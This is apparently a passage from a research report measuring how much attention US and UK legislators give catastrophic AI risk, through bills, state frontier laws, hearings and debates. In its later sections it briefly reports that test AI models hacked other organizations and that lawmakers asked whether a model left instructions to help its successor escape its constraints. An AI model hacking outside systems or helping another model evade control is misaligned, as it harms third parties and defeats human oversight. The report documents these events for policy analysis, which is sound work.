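The observatory also found that fewer provisions mention a risk or harm than propose strategies such as funding, convening or building institutions. It suggests that Congress may be more interested in using AI than in dealing with its downsides. This is plausible, but the categories overlap, because an order to study a risk gets both a strategy label and a risk label. Still, a corpus with many scholarships and research programs will have a low share for almost any individual risk. To find out which risks concern Congress most, a researcher could divide by the number of provisions that address at least one risk, instead of by all 147.

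### Bills introduced since January 2026

Hung and colleagues' corpus predates several prominent bills on loss of control. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", as Rozen reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026).

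Rozen explains that this means a model taking a risky action that its developer didn't intend. That is broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, because the developer might still be able to stop the model easily. But the bill is mainly about the ability to shut down powerful systems, so it would count under the narrow definition.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal on September 3 to permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department sets safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

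*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarizes the bill's two-part definition of superintelligence. The first part covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the first part includes systems that only match human abilities, the bill's definition is broader than the usual one.

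The bill would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. These measures are detailed enough that the bill would probably count as good coverage of all three risks in the bounds calculation. It would add one to each risk's count but only one document to the combined total.

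Even this bill could be miscounted. It had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on September 23, so a search of numbered bills that day would have missed it. Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it both the "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" and the "Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act", so a program that matches documents by title might count it twice.

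Other bills from 2026 are harder to classify. In March, Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers (U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, 2026). A draft of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), opens its findings with warnings from experts and industry leaders of catastrophic consequences. AGORA's annotators disregard findings, so they might treat it as a bill about construction. A language model that read the whole text could score it as briefly mentioning catastrophic risk.

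Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act, which the American Action Forum lists in its tracker, is mostly about research, education and the workforce. It would also create a center to define measures of AI safety and standardize red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The bill therefore meets the broad definition, but whether it meets the middle one depends on what the center would test for.

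### How many new bills would move the share

The two bills that clearly concern loss of control would barely change the overall result. Hung and colleagues' corpus averages about 113 documents per year, so at that rate about 100 more would have accumulated between late January and early December 2026. If the kill switch bill and the superintelligence bill were the only ones of those 100 with good coverage of AI pursuing its own goals, the share of documents with such coverage would rise from 10 of 684 (1.46%) to 12 of 784 (1.53%).

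If more than about 136 new documents were added, the share would fall despite the two bills. That could easily happen, because the denominator also includes 2026 bills on many other subjects. The American Action Forum lists proposals on parental controls for chatbots, data on how AI affects jobs, disclosure of copyrighted training material, tax credits for AI training, and research prizes. Executive orders and agency rules would add more documents.

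To find how many new bills it would take to reach a target share t, let m be the number of relevant documents already in a corpus of N. If every new document is relevant, the number needed is:

k = (tN − m) / (1 − t)

With m = 10, N = 684 and a target of 5%, k is 24.2/0.95, or about 25.5, so reaching the target would take 26 bills. The second column below uses this formula. The third assumes 100 new documents in total and shows how many of them would have to give good coverage to AI pursuing its own goals.

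| Target share | Relevant bills needed with no other new documents | Relevant bills needed among 100 new documents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 6 |
| 3% | 11 | 14 |
| 5% | 26 | 30 |
| 10% | 65 | 69 |

Raising the combined share for the three risks would take even more new bills, since it starts higher. To keep the minimum at 18.0%, 18 of the 100 new documents would have to mention at least one of the risks. If only the two bills did, the minimum would fall to 15.9%.

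A share that pools all the years since 2020 is therefore a poor way to detect a recent change. Yearly figures change much more quickly. Two relevant bills among 100 new documents would give a share of 2% for 2026 alone, and five would give 5%. But with so few relevant documents, one bill can make a large difference. If Sanders and Casar each introduced the superintelligence bill in their own chamber, counting both versions would raise the yearly share from 2% to 3%.

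These bills would not affect a count of enacted laws unless one of them passed. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the proposal was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. If their sponsors reintroduce them, a corpus that treats every introduced bill as a separate document would count the same proposals twice.

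## US state bills

States produce most American AI bills. Of the 1,804 bills in Pham and colleagues' study, 1,564 came from states and 240 from Congress. The most detailed breakdown by subject is *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit. It classifies 210 bills introduced in 42 states in 2025.

They chose bills that could affect companies developing or using AI, including rules for government agencies that would also bind their suppliers. They left out hundreds of others, such as bills that mention AI in passing, revise criminal law, or deal with elections, housing or public education. In their chart, frontier and foundation models make up 2.9% and AI safety 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for automated decisions, 10.9% for generative AI and 9.6% for employment.

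### Labels and bills

These figures can't be percentages of 210 bills, because one bill would be 0.48%, which rounds to 0.5%, and the chart gives finance 0.4%. If finance has a single entry, only a total of 239 entries fits every percentage in the chart. The 29 extra entries are probably bills counted again under a second label, since Gluck and colleagues list California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act under both frontier models and AI safety in a supplement.

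Multiplying each percentage by 239 gives the number of labels, and dividing that number by 210 gives the share of bills:

| Category | Published percentage | Implied number of labels | Percentage of the 210 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI | 14.6% | 35 | 16.7% |
| Automated decisions | 11.7% | 28 | 13.3% |
| Generative AI | 10.9% | 26 | 12.4% |
| Employment | 9.6% | 23 | 11.0% |
| AI safety | 5.4% | 13 | 6.2% |
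| Chatbots | 3.8% | 9 | 4.3% |
| Frontier and foundation models | 2.9% | 7 | 3.3% |

Gluck and colleagues describe the published figures as percentages of bills, which understates every category, but only slightly, because few bills have more than one label.

The "AI safety" label covers transparency and accountability measures that reduce harm from AI, such as safety testing, published safety protocols and protection for whistleblowers. The definition doesn't mention catastrophe or set a minimum scale of harm. Besides SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the supplement lists two California bills as examples. SB 813 would have created independent organizations to set safety standards and certify developers who met them. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, where people could report misconduct. That bill could have covered an auditor who only checks hiring tools for bias.

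The frontier category is closer to the middle definition of catastrophic risk. Gluck and colleagues explain that frontier bills aim to prevent large-scale failures that injure people or damage critical infrastructure, while bills on automated decisions mostly target discrimination and harm to individuals. They name bills in California, New York, Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois.

Adding the two categories would count SB 53 and the RAISE Act twice. Between 13 and 18 of the 210 bills (6.2% to 8.6%) have at least one of the two labels. That range is a suitable estimate for the broad definition. The seven frontier bills (3.3%) are a better estimate for the middle definition. The chart has no category for loss of control alone.

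### The same seven bills in larger counts

Other organizations count far more bills. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes a student-led University of Florida review of more than 1,000 state bills from 2025. Over half fell into five topics: government use of AI (20%, or at least 200 bills), consumer protection (113), transparency and labeling (91), child safety, and biometrics, which included deepfakes. There were almost as many bills on government use alone as in Gluck and colleagues' entire corpus.

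MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, found 1,136 bills in the same year (*2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025). Its list covers autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and budget items for AI education. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 1,033.

If each corpus contained the same seven frontier bills, their share would be:

| Corpus | Bills | Share on frontier models |
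|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 3.3% |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | More than 1,000 | Under 0.7% |
| NCSL | 1,033 | 0.7% |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 0.6% |
| Pham and colleagues | 1,804 | 0.4% |

The highest share is more than eight times the lowest, although every row uses the same frontier bills. The last row is the roughest because Pham and colleagues' corpus runs from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, so it includes earlier frontier bills and misses any introduced later in 2025. The corpus would need to contain about 60 frontier bills to match the 3.3% in the first row.

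Even among bills that regulate companies, the share devoted to frontier AI depends on the tracker, because trackers disagree about which bills regulate companies. Gluck and colleagues found 160 bills with obligations for industry in their own corpus and 295 in NCSL's list. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, cite an NCSL figure of 589 private-sector AI bills for 2025. Seven frontier bills would be 4.4%, 2.4% or 1.2% of these totals.

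Pham and colleagues' own results contain no figure for catastrophic risk. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each bill belongs to each group. It produced 12 topics, which the researchers combined by hand into seven clusters. One cluster, on task forces, has 531 bills, but no cluster is about frontier models. As in the study of British speeches, a subject this small was unlikely to get its own topic, especially since frontier bills share words such as "developer", "audit" and "risk" with bills on discrimination.

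At least one relevant bill, Vermont's H.341, ended up in the consumer-protection cluster. It would set safety standards for developers of "inherently dangerous" AI systems. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe it as combining risks that other states cover separately in bills on foundation models and automated decisions. The method was too coarse to detect legislators' attention to catastrophic risk, so the cluster names alone could give the false impression that they had ignored it.

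The smaller corpus is better for studying what rules legislators want for AI companies, while a larger one is better for studying how they divide their attention among all AI issues. Measured the second way, well under 1% of bills concern frontier models.

### How three frontier bills became law

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who favored whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations in their report. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced a new bill, SB 53, which became law in September 2025.

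Gluck and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act left out two requirements that were in the 2024 bill, SB 1047. These were third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. The shutdown requirement addressed loss of control most directly. Counting SB 1047 and SB 53 as one frontier bill each would show no change, even though SB 53 does less about that risk.

SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety policies and send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

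New York's RAISE Act originally defined frontier models as those that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also covered models made from these by distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's abilities, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would make it nearly identical to California's law. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that they did so in spring 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), citing the law firm Wiley, gives the effective date as January 1, 2027.

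Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its legislature passed in May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), the law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits. Duball and White (2026) noted in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that no other state had required such audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, an advocacy group for startups.

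Connecticut is a borderline case. Engine describes the state's SB 5 as regulating frontier developers, but Brennen (2026) explains in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections for those developers' employees, without requiring risk assessments, incident reports or audits. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with frontier oversight laws (California, New York and Illinois) and did not include Connecticut.

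### The share of enacted laws

In its annual count of enacted laws, New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs, found 159 AI laws for 2025, with data center laws counted separately. Two of the 159 (1.3%) were frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States enacted another 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026. Including SB 315, which Pritzker signed five days later, three of 269 laws (1.1%) were frontier laws.

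A looser definition raises the figure only a little. It is 1.5% if Connecticut's law is counted, and 1.9% if New York's amendment is also counted as a separate law, assuming both are among Brennen's 109.

As with introduced bills, the choice of corpus makes a much larger difference:

| Laws counted | Total | Frontier laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluck and colleagues: private-sector bills passed in 2025 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
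| MultiState: all AI laws by November 21, 2025 | 136 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Brennen: all AI laws in 2025 | 159 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Brennen: 2025 to July 1, 2026, plus SB 315 | 269 | 3 | 1.1% |

The 10% in the first row includes bills that were still waiting for a governor's signature. Newsom later vetoed at least one of them, a bill on children's use of chatbots. MultiState's figure is low partly because Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act. Brennen's totals are the best available because they cover a full year and continue into the next year using the same method.

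Of the 136 laws MultiState counted, 65 (48%) concern deepfakes, and only 26 impose specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. SB 53 is one of those 26 (3.8%) and one of four laws that MultiState classifies as broad mandates on developers.

Frontier bills passed more often than most others in Gluck and colleagues' corpus of 210 bills. Two of the seven (29%) passed their legislatures, compared with about 10% of the whole corpus. With so few frontier bills, the rate would have dropped to 14% if one of the two had not passed.

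### Why three laws may matter more than their number suggests

While a deepfake law usually governs what people in one state may do with a tool, a frontier law affects how a company tests and manages a model that people use everywhere. A developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for Californians and another for everyone else, and many smaller companies build their products on the same models.

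OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing similar efforts. According to Engine, the company described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. If that happens, the number of states with frontier laws will understate the laws' reach, and other legislatures will have less reason to copy them.

The three laws overlap, however. A company that complies with California's law has already done much of what New York requires, so the second law adds less protection than the first did. Illinois's audits are the clearest addition. Until they start, the laws depend heavily on what companies disclose, which Brundage criticized as a weakness of SB 53. AEI's report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

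A researcher could give the frontier laws extra weight to reflect their reach, but each would have to count as about ten ordinary laws to raise the share from 1.1% to 10%. That weight seems defensible for SB 53 but harder to justify for a second law with nearly the same requirements.

### Chatbots and children in 2026

Chatbots became the largest new subject of the 2026 sessions. Gluck and colleagues' chart implies nine chatbot bills in 2025, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100. The real increase may be smaller, because the Forum produced both counts and may have used a wider definition for the tracker.

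Brennen's count is the best classification of enacted laws so far. By July 1, states had enacted 109 AI laws, of which 14 (13%) covered companion chatbots or similar products. Adding the 28 data center laws to the total lowers that share to 10%. No new state had enacted a full frontier law by that date.

The count of chatbot laws also varies with the definition. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed 12 states in September. Two of them, California and New York, had acted in 2025, which leaves ten new states, compared with Brennen's 14. Three of the 12 laws were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

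California added more laws after Brennen's cutoff. On September 10, Newsom signed a package to protect children online that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). By September 30, the state had enacted more AI laws, including protections for workers (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The share of frontier laws for all of 2026 could therefore be lower than in the midyear figures.

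Chatbots gained a great deal of attention, but the share of bills on frontier models did not obviously fall. Early in the year, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named eight frontier bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, alongside more than 60 chatbot bills in 30 states. SB 315 brings the frontier total to at least nine. Engine counted more than 1,500 AI bills in the session, so the frontier share was at least about 0.6%, the same as in MultiState's larger count for 2025.

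Federal pressure may have affected what states passed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, but the order listed child safety and data centers among the subjects on which federal law should not override state law. Brennen suggests that this made those subjects safer for states to pursue. A legislature that passed a chatbot law instead of a frontier law might have been avoiding a lawsuit, so its choice is weaker evidence of what its members consider important.

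Later reviews are less useful for calculating a share. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, released a report on December 1 that discusses safety guardrails, chatbots, watermarks and digital replicas, but its announcement gives no percentages. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) sorts enacted laws into consumer transparency, health care and employment. Those categories either leave a frontier law out of the count or make it look like a consumer-protection law.

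The growth in chatbot laws also makes "safety" a worse search term than it was in 2025. Many of these laws require safety protocols for users who talk about suicide, which the broad definition would include but the middle one would not. Four of the eight frontier bills that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named also contain requirements for protecting children, such as publishing a child protection plan.

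Even a search for shutdown powers can return laws that aren't about loss of control. Engine reports that Tennessee's SB 1493 lets courts order companies to shut down or retrain a model. But the offense is knowingly training AI to do things such as simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, so the law is about companionship.

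## Legislative hearings and parliamentary debates

Legislators can respond to the news within days in hearings and debates, but what they say is harder to count than the bills they propose, because a single hearing contains statements, questions and answers from many people, often on unrelated subjects.

### Hearings, witnesses, questions and minutes

Researchers can count hearings, witnesses, speakers, questions, sentences or minutes. Committee chairs decide which hearings to hold, so a count of hearings mostly reflects the majority party's priorities. Questions are better evidence of what individual members care about. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) point out in *C-QUERI* that members of both parties get a guaranteed turn to ask questions in congressional hearings. They add that many questions are really accusations, so a question about extinction doesn't prove that the member wants to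 learn about it.

The unit can change the share enormously. Suppose a hearing counts if at least one of its n witnesses talks about catastrophic risk. If a fraction p of all witnesses do so, and committees choose witnesses independently, the expected share of hearings is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With four witnesses per hearing and p at 10%, at least one witness discusses catastrophic risk in 34% of hearings. If a hearing counts only when at least three of the four discuss it, the share falls to 0.4%. If minutes are counted instead, one witness who spends five minutes on the subject in a two-and-a-half-hour hearing accounts for 3% of the time.

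### Six Senate hearings on AI oversight

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed study of what Congress heard about AI in 2023 and 2024. It covers six hearings by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. Three hearings were about AI rules in general, and the others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

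Leach doesn't calculate a share, but readers can make a rough estimate from the witness list. Five of the witnesses are known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI: Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell at the second hearing, and Helen Toner and William Saunders at the sixth.

| Unit | On catastrophic risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings with the subject in the title | 0 of 6 | 0% |
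| Hearings with at least one of the five witnesses | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Witnesses | 5 of 21 | 24% |
| Minutes, if each of the five spent ten on the subject | 50 of 900 | 6% |

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". Counting him raises the share to half of the hearings and 29% of the witnesses.

The five witnesses were concentrated in two of the six hearings. If the subcommittee had assigned them at random, about four hearings would have included at least one. Committees tend to group witnesses by subject, so the formula above usually overstates the share of hearings with at least one such witness.

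Leach read the testimony for ideas that the technology industry promoted and senators repeated, coding passages of one to six lines. Three stood out:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies must build it to protect American values and stay ahead of China.

All three concern the future, and Leach concludes that they pushed present harms such as scams, discrimination and environmental damage into the background. This partly supports the complaint that talk about the future distracts from the present, though the talk Leach describes was mostly about benefits. Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer, while admitting that current systems couldn't. Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Even Russell, a prominent critic of the race to build advanced AI,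 estimated that the technology could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

Senators who discussed extreme risk didn't necessarily favor strong measures against it. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away but said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this to the belief that AI is inevitable. A count of mentions would include Blumenthal's concern but not this reluctance to act.

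The conclusion about present harms is also open to question. The hearings on journalism and deepfakes dealt with existing problems and included eight of the 21 witnesses (38%). Discrimination and environmental damage, which Leach emphasizes, had no hearing of their own in the series.

A thematic analysis can show how an argument works and who repeats it, but not how common it is. Leach quotes representative passages without reporting how many fit each theme. Catastrophic risk isn't one of the three themes, but that doesn't mean it was rare, because Leach was looking for ideas that served the industry's interests.

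Even the number of industry witnesses is unclear. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of those (38%) are listed only under the technology industry. The count rises to 11 (52%) with industry witnesses who also have a second category, such as academia, and to 13 (62%) when former industry employees are added.

### Datasets for a proper count

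Two public datasets make larger studies of hearings possible:

| | CoCoHD | C-QUERI |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 32,697 | 16,130 |
| Period | January 1997 to January 2024 | 2003 to transcripts available in April 2022 |
| Main advantage | Covers more hearings and years | Separates speakers and pairs questions with answers |

Neither C-QUERI nor CoCoHD covers the recent growth in talk about AI. C-QUERI ends before the 2023 hearings, and CoCoHD ends before the last two hearings that Leach studied. Updating them takes time because the government publishes transcripts months or years after a hearing. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, found no transcripts for 2021 and 2022 from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had prioritized video during the pandemic.

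Their case study of energy policy is a useful template. The researchers split that committee's transcripts into more than two million sentences and kept about 160,000 that contained at least one of 100 energy-related words. They labeled 1,000 of these by hand. Two people coded each sentence independently, and a third settled disagreements. The labels recorded whether a sentence favored fossil fuels, opposed them, was neutral or had nothing to do with energy policy. The researchers then trained language models to label the rest.

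Of the 1,000 sentences, 291 were irrelevant. If that proportion holds for all 160,000 and the keywords missed little, roughly 6% of the committee's sentences were about energy, even though "Energy" is in the committee's name. A subject's share of sentences can therefore be low even when a committee takes it seriously, because hearings contain so much procedure, courtesy and discussion of other matters.

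No published study appears to have measured the share of hearing time spent on catastrophic AI risk. A researcher could adapt the same method:

1. Collect all hearings that mention AI, and mark the ones that are mainly about it.
2. Split the transcripts by speaker, and record each speaker's party and role.
3. Select the sentences that mention AI, with a few sentences on either side for context.
4. Have two people label a random sample by subject (loss of control, mass-casualty misuse, present harm or something else) and by attitude (concerned, doubtful or neutral).
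5. Use a language model to label the rest, and correct its errors with the hand-labeled sample.
6. Publish the shares of hearings, witnesses, questions and words separately.

The second step also introduces errors. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 passages that their program had attributed to a single speaker and found 302 mistakes. In three-quarters of these, the program ran separate passages together. Such a mistake could combine a senator's question about extinction with a witness's answer about jobs. The program that distinguished questions from answers was right 87% of the time.

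One person can label a small set of hearings by hand. The average transcript in CoCoHD has 1,810 sentences, so six hearings of that length have about 11,000. At 400 sentences an hour, labeling them all would take about 27 hours.

### British parliamentary debates

In the University of Helsinki project on British speeches, sentences from 2015 to 2022 fell into four groups, and the dominant subjects were health care, data protection, Brexit and industry. The project doesn't report what percentage of sentences belonged to the later group on AI's risks.

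The number of speeches also varied greatly by year. More than 250 of the 1,025 speeches date from 2018, when a House of Lords committee's report on AI came up for debate, while only four documents date from 2015. An average for the whole period therefore depends heavily on what politicians discussed in 2018.

Two recent debates are short enough to count by hand. On December 10, 2025, members of the House of Commons debated "AI safety" for 90 minutes. The full text is on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes official transcripts. Iqbal Mohamed, who opened the debate, defined the subject as the possibility of AI directly harming or killing people, for instance through biological threats or by escaping human control. Most of the other speakers discussed different topics, including chatbots that give dangerous advice, gender bias, scams, copyright, the use of AI in schools, and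 an AI copy that one member had built of himself to answer constituents' questions.

In a narrower House of Lords debate on January 8, 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Fairfax asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of the security service MI5 had warned of systems that might evade human oversight.

The table counts everyone who gave a speech, including the ministers who replied. It leaves out the chair and the four members of the Commons who only interrupted briefly.

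| Unit | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers who mentioned loss of control or another catastrophic risk | 9 of 16 (56%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Speakers who made it their main subject | 2 of 16 (13%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Length of those speakers' speeches | 27 of 90 minutes (30%) | 19 of 52 minutes (37%) |

Another reader might classify a few of the speeches differently. The 30% figure for the Commons counts the full speeches of Mohamed and Ben Lake, who asked the government to seek a global prohibition on superintelligence. Mohamed's opening speech took 24 minutes, but only about a third of it dealt with extinction, loss of control and deceptive AI. Counting just that part and Lake's three minutes reduces the Commons share to about 12%. Classifying debates by title would have counted all 90 minutes as AI safety.

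Speakers in the Commons debate used the word "safety" with different meanings. Mohamed used it for threats to human life. Shockat Adam complained that the government had narrowed the AI Security Institute's work to cybercrime, biological hacking and national security, and wanted it to "restore safety" by including bias and discrimination. In Adam's sense of the word, more attention to safety would have meant a smaller share for catastrophic risk.

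Speakers can also mention catastrophic risk while doubting it or the proposals to address it. The Conservative spokesman, Ben Spencer, acknowledged that colleagues had raised existential risk, then argued that it would be naive to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI. In the Lords, Baroness Bennett mentioned human-level AI mainly to say that many experts considered it hype, and spent most of her speech on power cuts and the resilience of computer systems.

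Campaigners influenced both debates. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, and urged every member to read its briefing. Fairfax had help from ControlAI, another campaign group, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned its briefings. At least four speakers in the two debates cited the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and Baroness Cass shortened her speech because others had already used some of her quotations. The speeches are still evidence of attention, since politicians choose which briefings to use. But one active campaign group can raise the count quickly, and speeches that rely on the same briefing aren't independent evidence of concern.

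### A score for every member of Congress

Another approach is to count politicians rather than speeches. In January 2026, a privately run project used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. GPT-4o then rated how concerned each member was about existential risk, how much they focused on competition with China, and how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most tasks.

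The search found no substantial quotes for 151 members. About 20 took AGI seriously, and the published list names 21. Seven of the 21 saw AGI mainly as a race with China. The other 14 voiced at least some concern about safety, though the project described that concern as partial or uncertain for four of them.

Congress has 535 voting seats, so about 384 members had usable quotes. The shares are:

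| Group | Members | Share of all 535 | Share of the 384 with quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took AGI seriously | 21 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Also voiced some concern about safety | 14 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Also voiced it clearly | 10 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Silent members are counted as unconcerned under the first denominator and excluded from the second. The true share of concerned members could be higher than either estimate, because some may worry about the subject without having said so publicly.

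The list also doesn't match the middle definition of catastrophic risk. Senator Mike Rounds is on it because he warned about AI-assisted pandemics, which clearly qualify. Senator Chris Murphy is also on it, though he worried mostly about job losses and the effect on people's spiritual lives. A member who feared AI-made pathogens but didn't take AGI seriously would be missing from all three rows.

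The project's creator called the results subjective and noisy, and warned that politicians' views change constantly. AI wrote much of the code. Checks of many quotes turned up few errors, and the scores looked reasonable in spot checks. But the evidence for some members was thin. Representative Dan Crenshaw, for example, made the list because of a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone.

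### From the April roundtable to the autumn of 2026

Talk about catastrophe became much more common over the following months. In April, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with technology executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes the roundtable and names eight lawmakers, whose subjects included government data, deepfake pornography, the war with Iran and energy use. Only one, Representative Eli Crane, asked directly whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". That is one in eight lawmakers, or 13%, and the share rises to 25% if Representative Maxwell Frost's warning that "the house is on fire" in ten years also counts.

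A dataset of formal hearings might miss the event altogether, since it was a roundtable.

Nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 for hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). Their letter followed reports that test models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organizations. They warned that such an incident could lead to "a much larger catastrophe", but also devoted a paragraph to job losses.

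None of the 19 signatories was on the January list of 21 members. Eighteen of the signatories hold voting seats, so adding them to the 14 members with safety concerns would give 32, or 6% of Congress. Signing a letter is weaker evidence than making a speech, but the comparison shows how quickly the January count became incomplete.

*Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked OpenAI, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted hearings, but only the majority could schedule them. A count of hearings would therefore miss this demand unless the majority agreed to it.

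Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September set off a much larger reaction. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported responses from both parties. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, discussed legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on a television talk show. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session of the House. But the House had only four working days left before the November elections, as Solender noted, so lawmakers had little time to turn the statements into hearings.

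Much of the discussion took place outside the settings that hearing datasets cover. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties, whose speakers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A private briefing leaves no public transcript to count, even though senators who attend may be giving the subject more attention than those who post a sentence online. A corpus limited to Congress would also leave out an October hearing at which former AI company insiders warned the New York City Council about losing control of AI (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

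Legislators discussed catastrophic risk more, but they did not agree about it. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described continuing divisions in mid-September, even as senators from both parties negotiated over possible legislation. A week later, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that some Republicans dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a way for companies to make money. A keyword search would count those dismissals as attention to catastrophic risk, which in one sense they are, but they don't show support for acting on it.

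On September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill on frontier AI by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected but said he shared the safety concerns and was working with two other senators on a bill about catastrophic risk. Two more Democrats spoke in favor of Warner's bill. All four senators would count as speaking about AI safety, although they disagreed about what to do and the bill did not pass.

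Amram's new tracker, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026), builds on the January project and is the best available sign of how far opinion has moved. Grading the members of the next Congress in November, Amram counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) who had made statements that took catastrophic risk seriously. Together they make up 30% of Congress, compared with 2.6% in the January scoring.

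The two figures aren't directly comparable because Amram used a different rubric, which didn't require members to take AGI seriously, and because the elections changed who was in the group. Claude assigned the initial grades. Amram checked those of nearly every senator but reviewed House members' grades less thoroughly.

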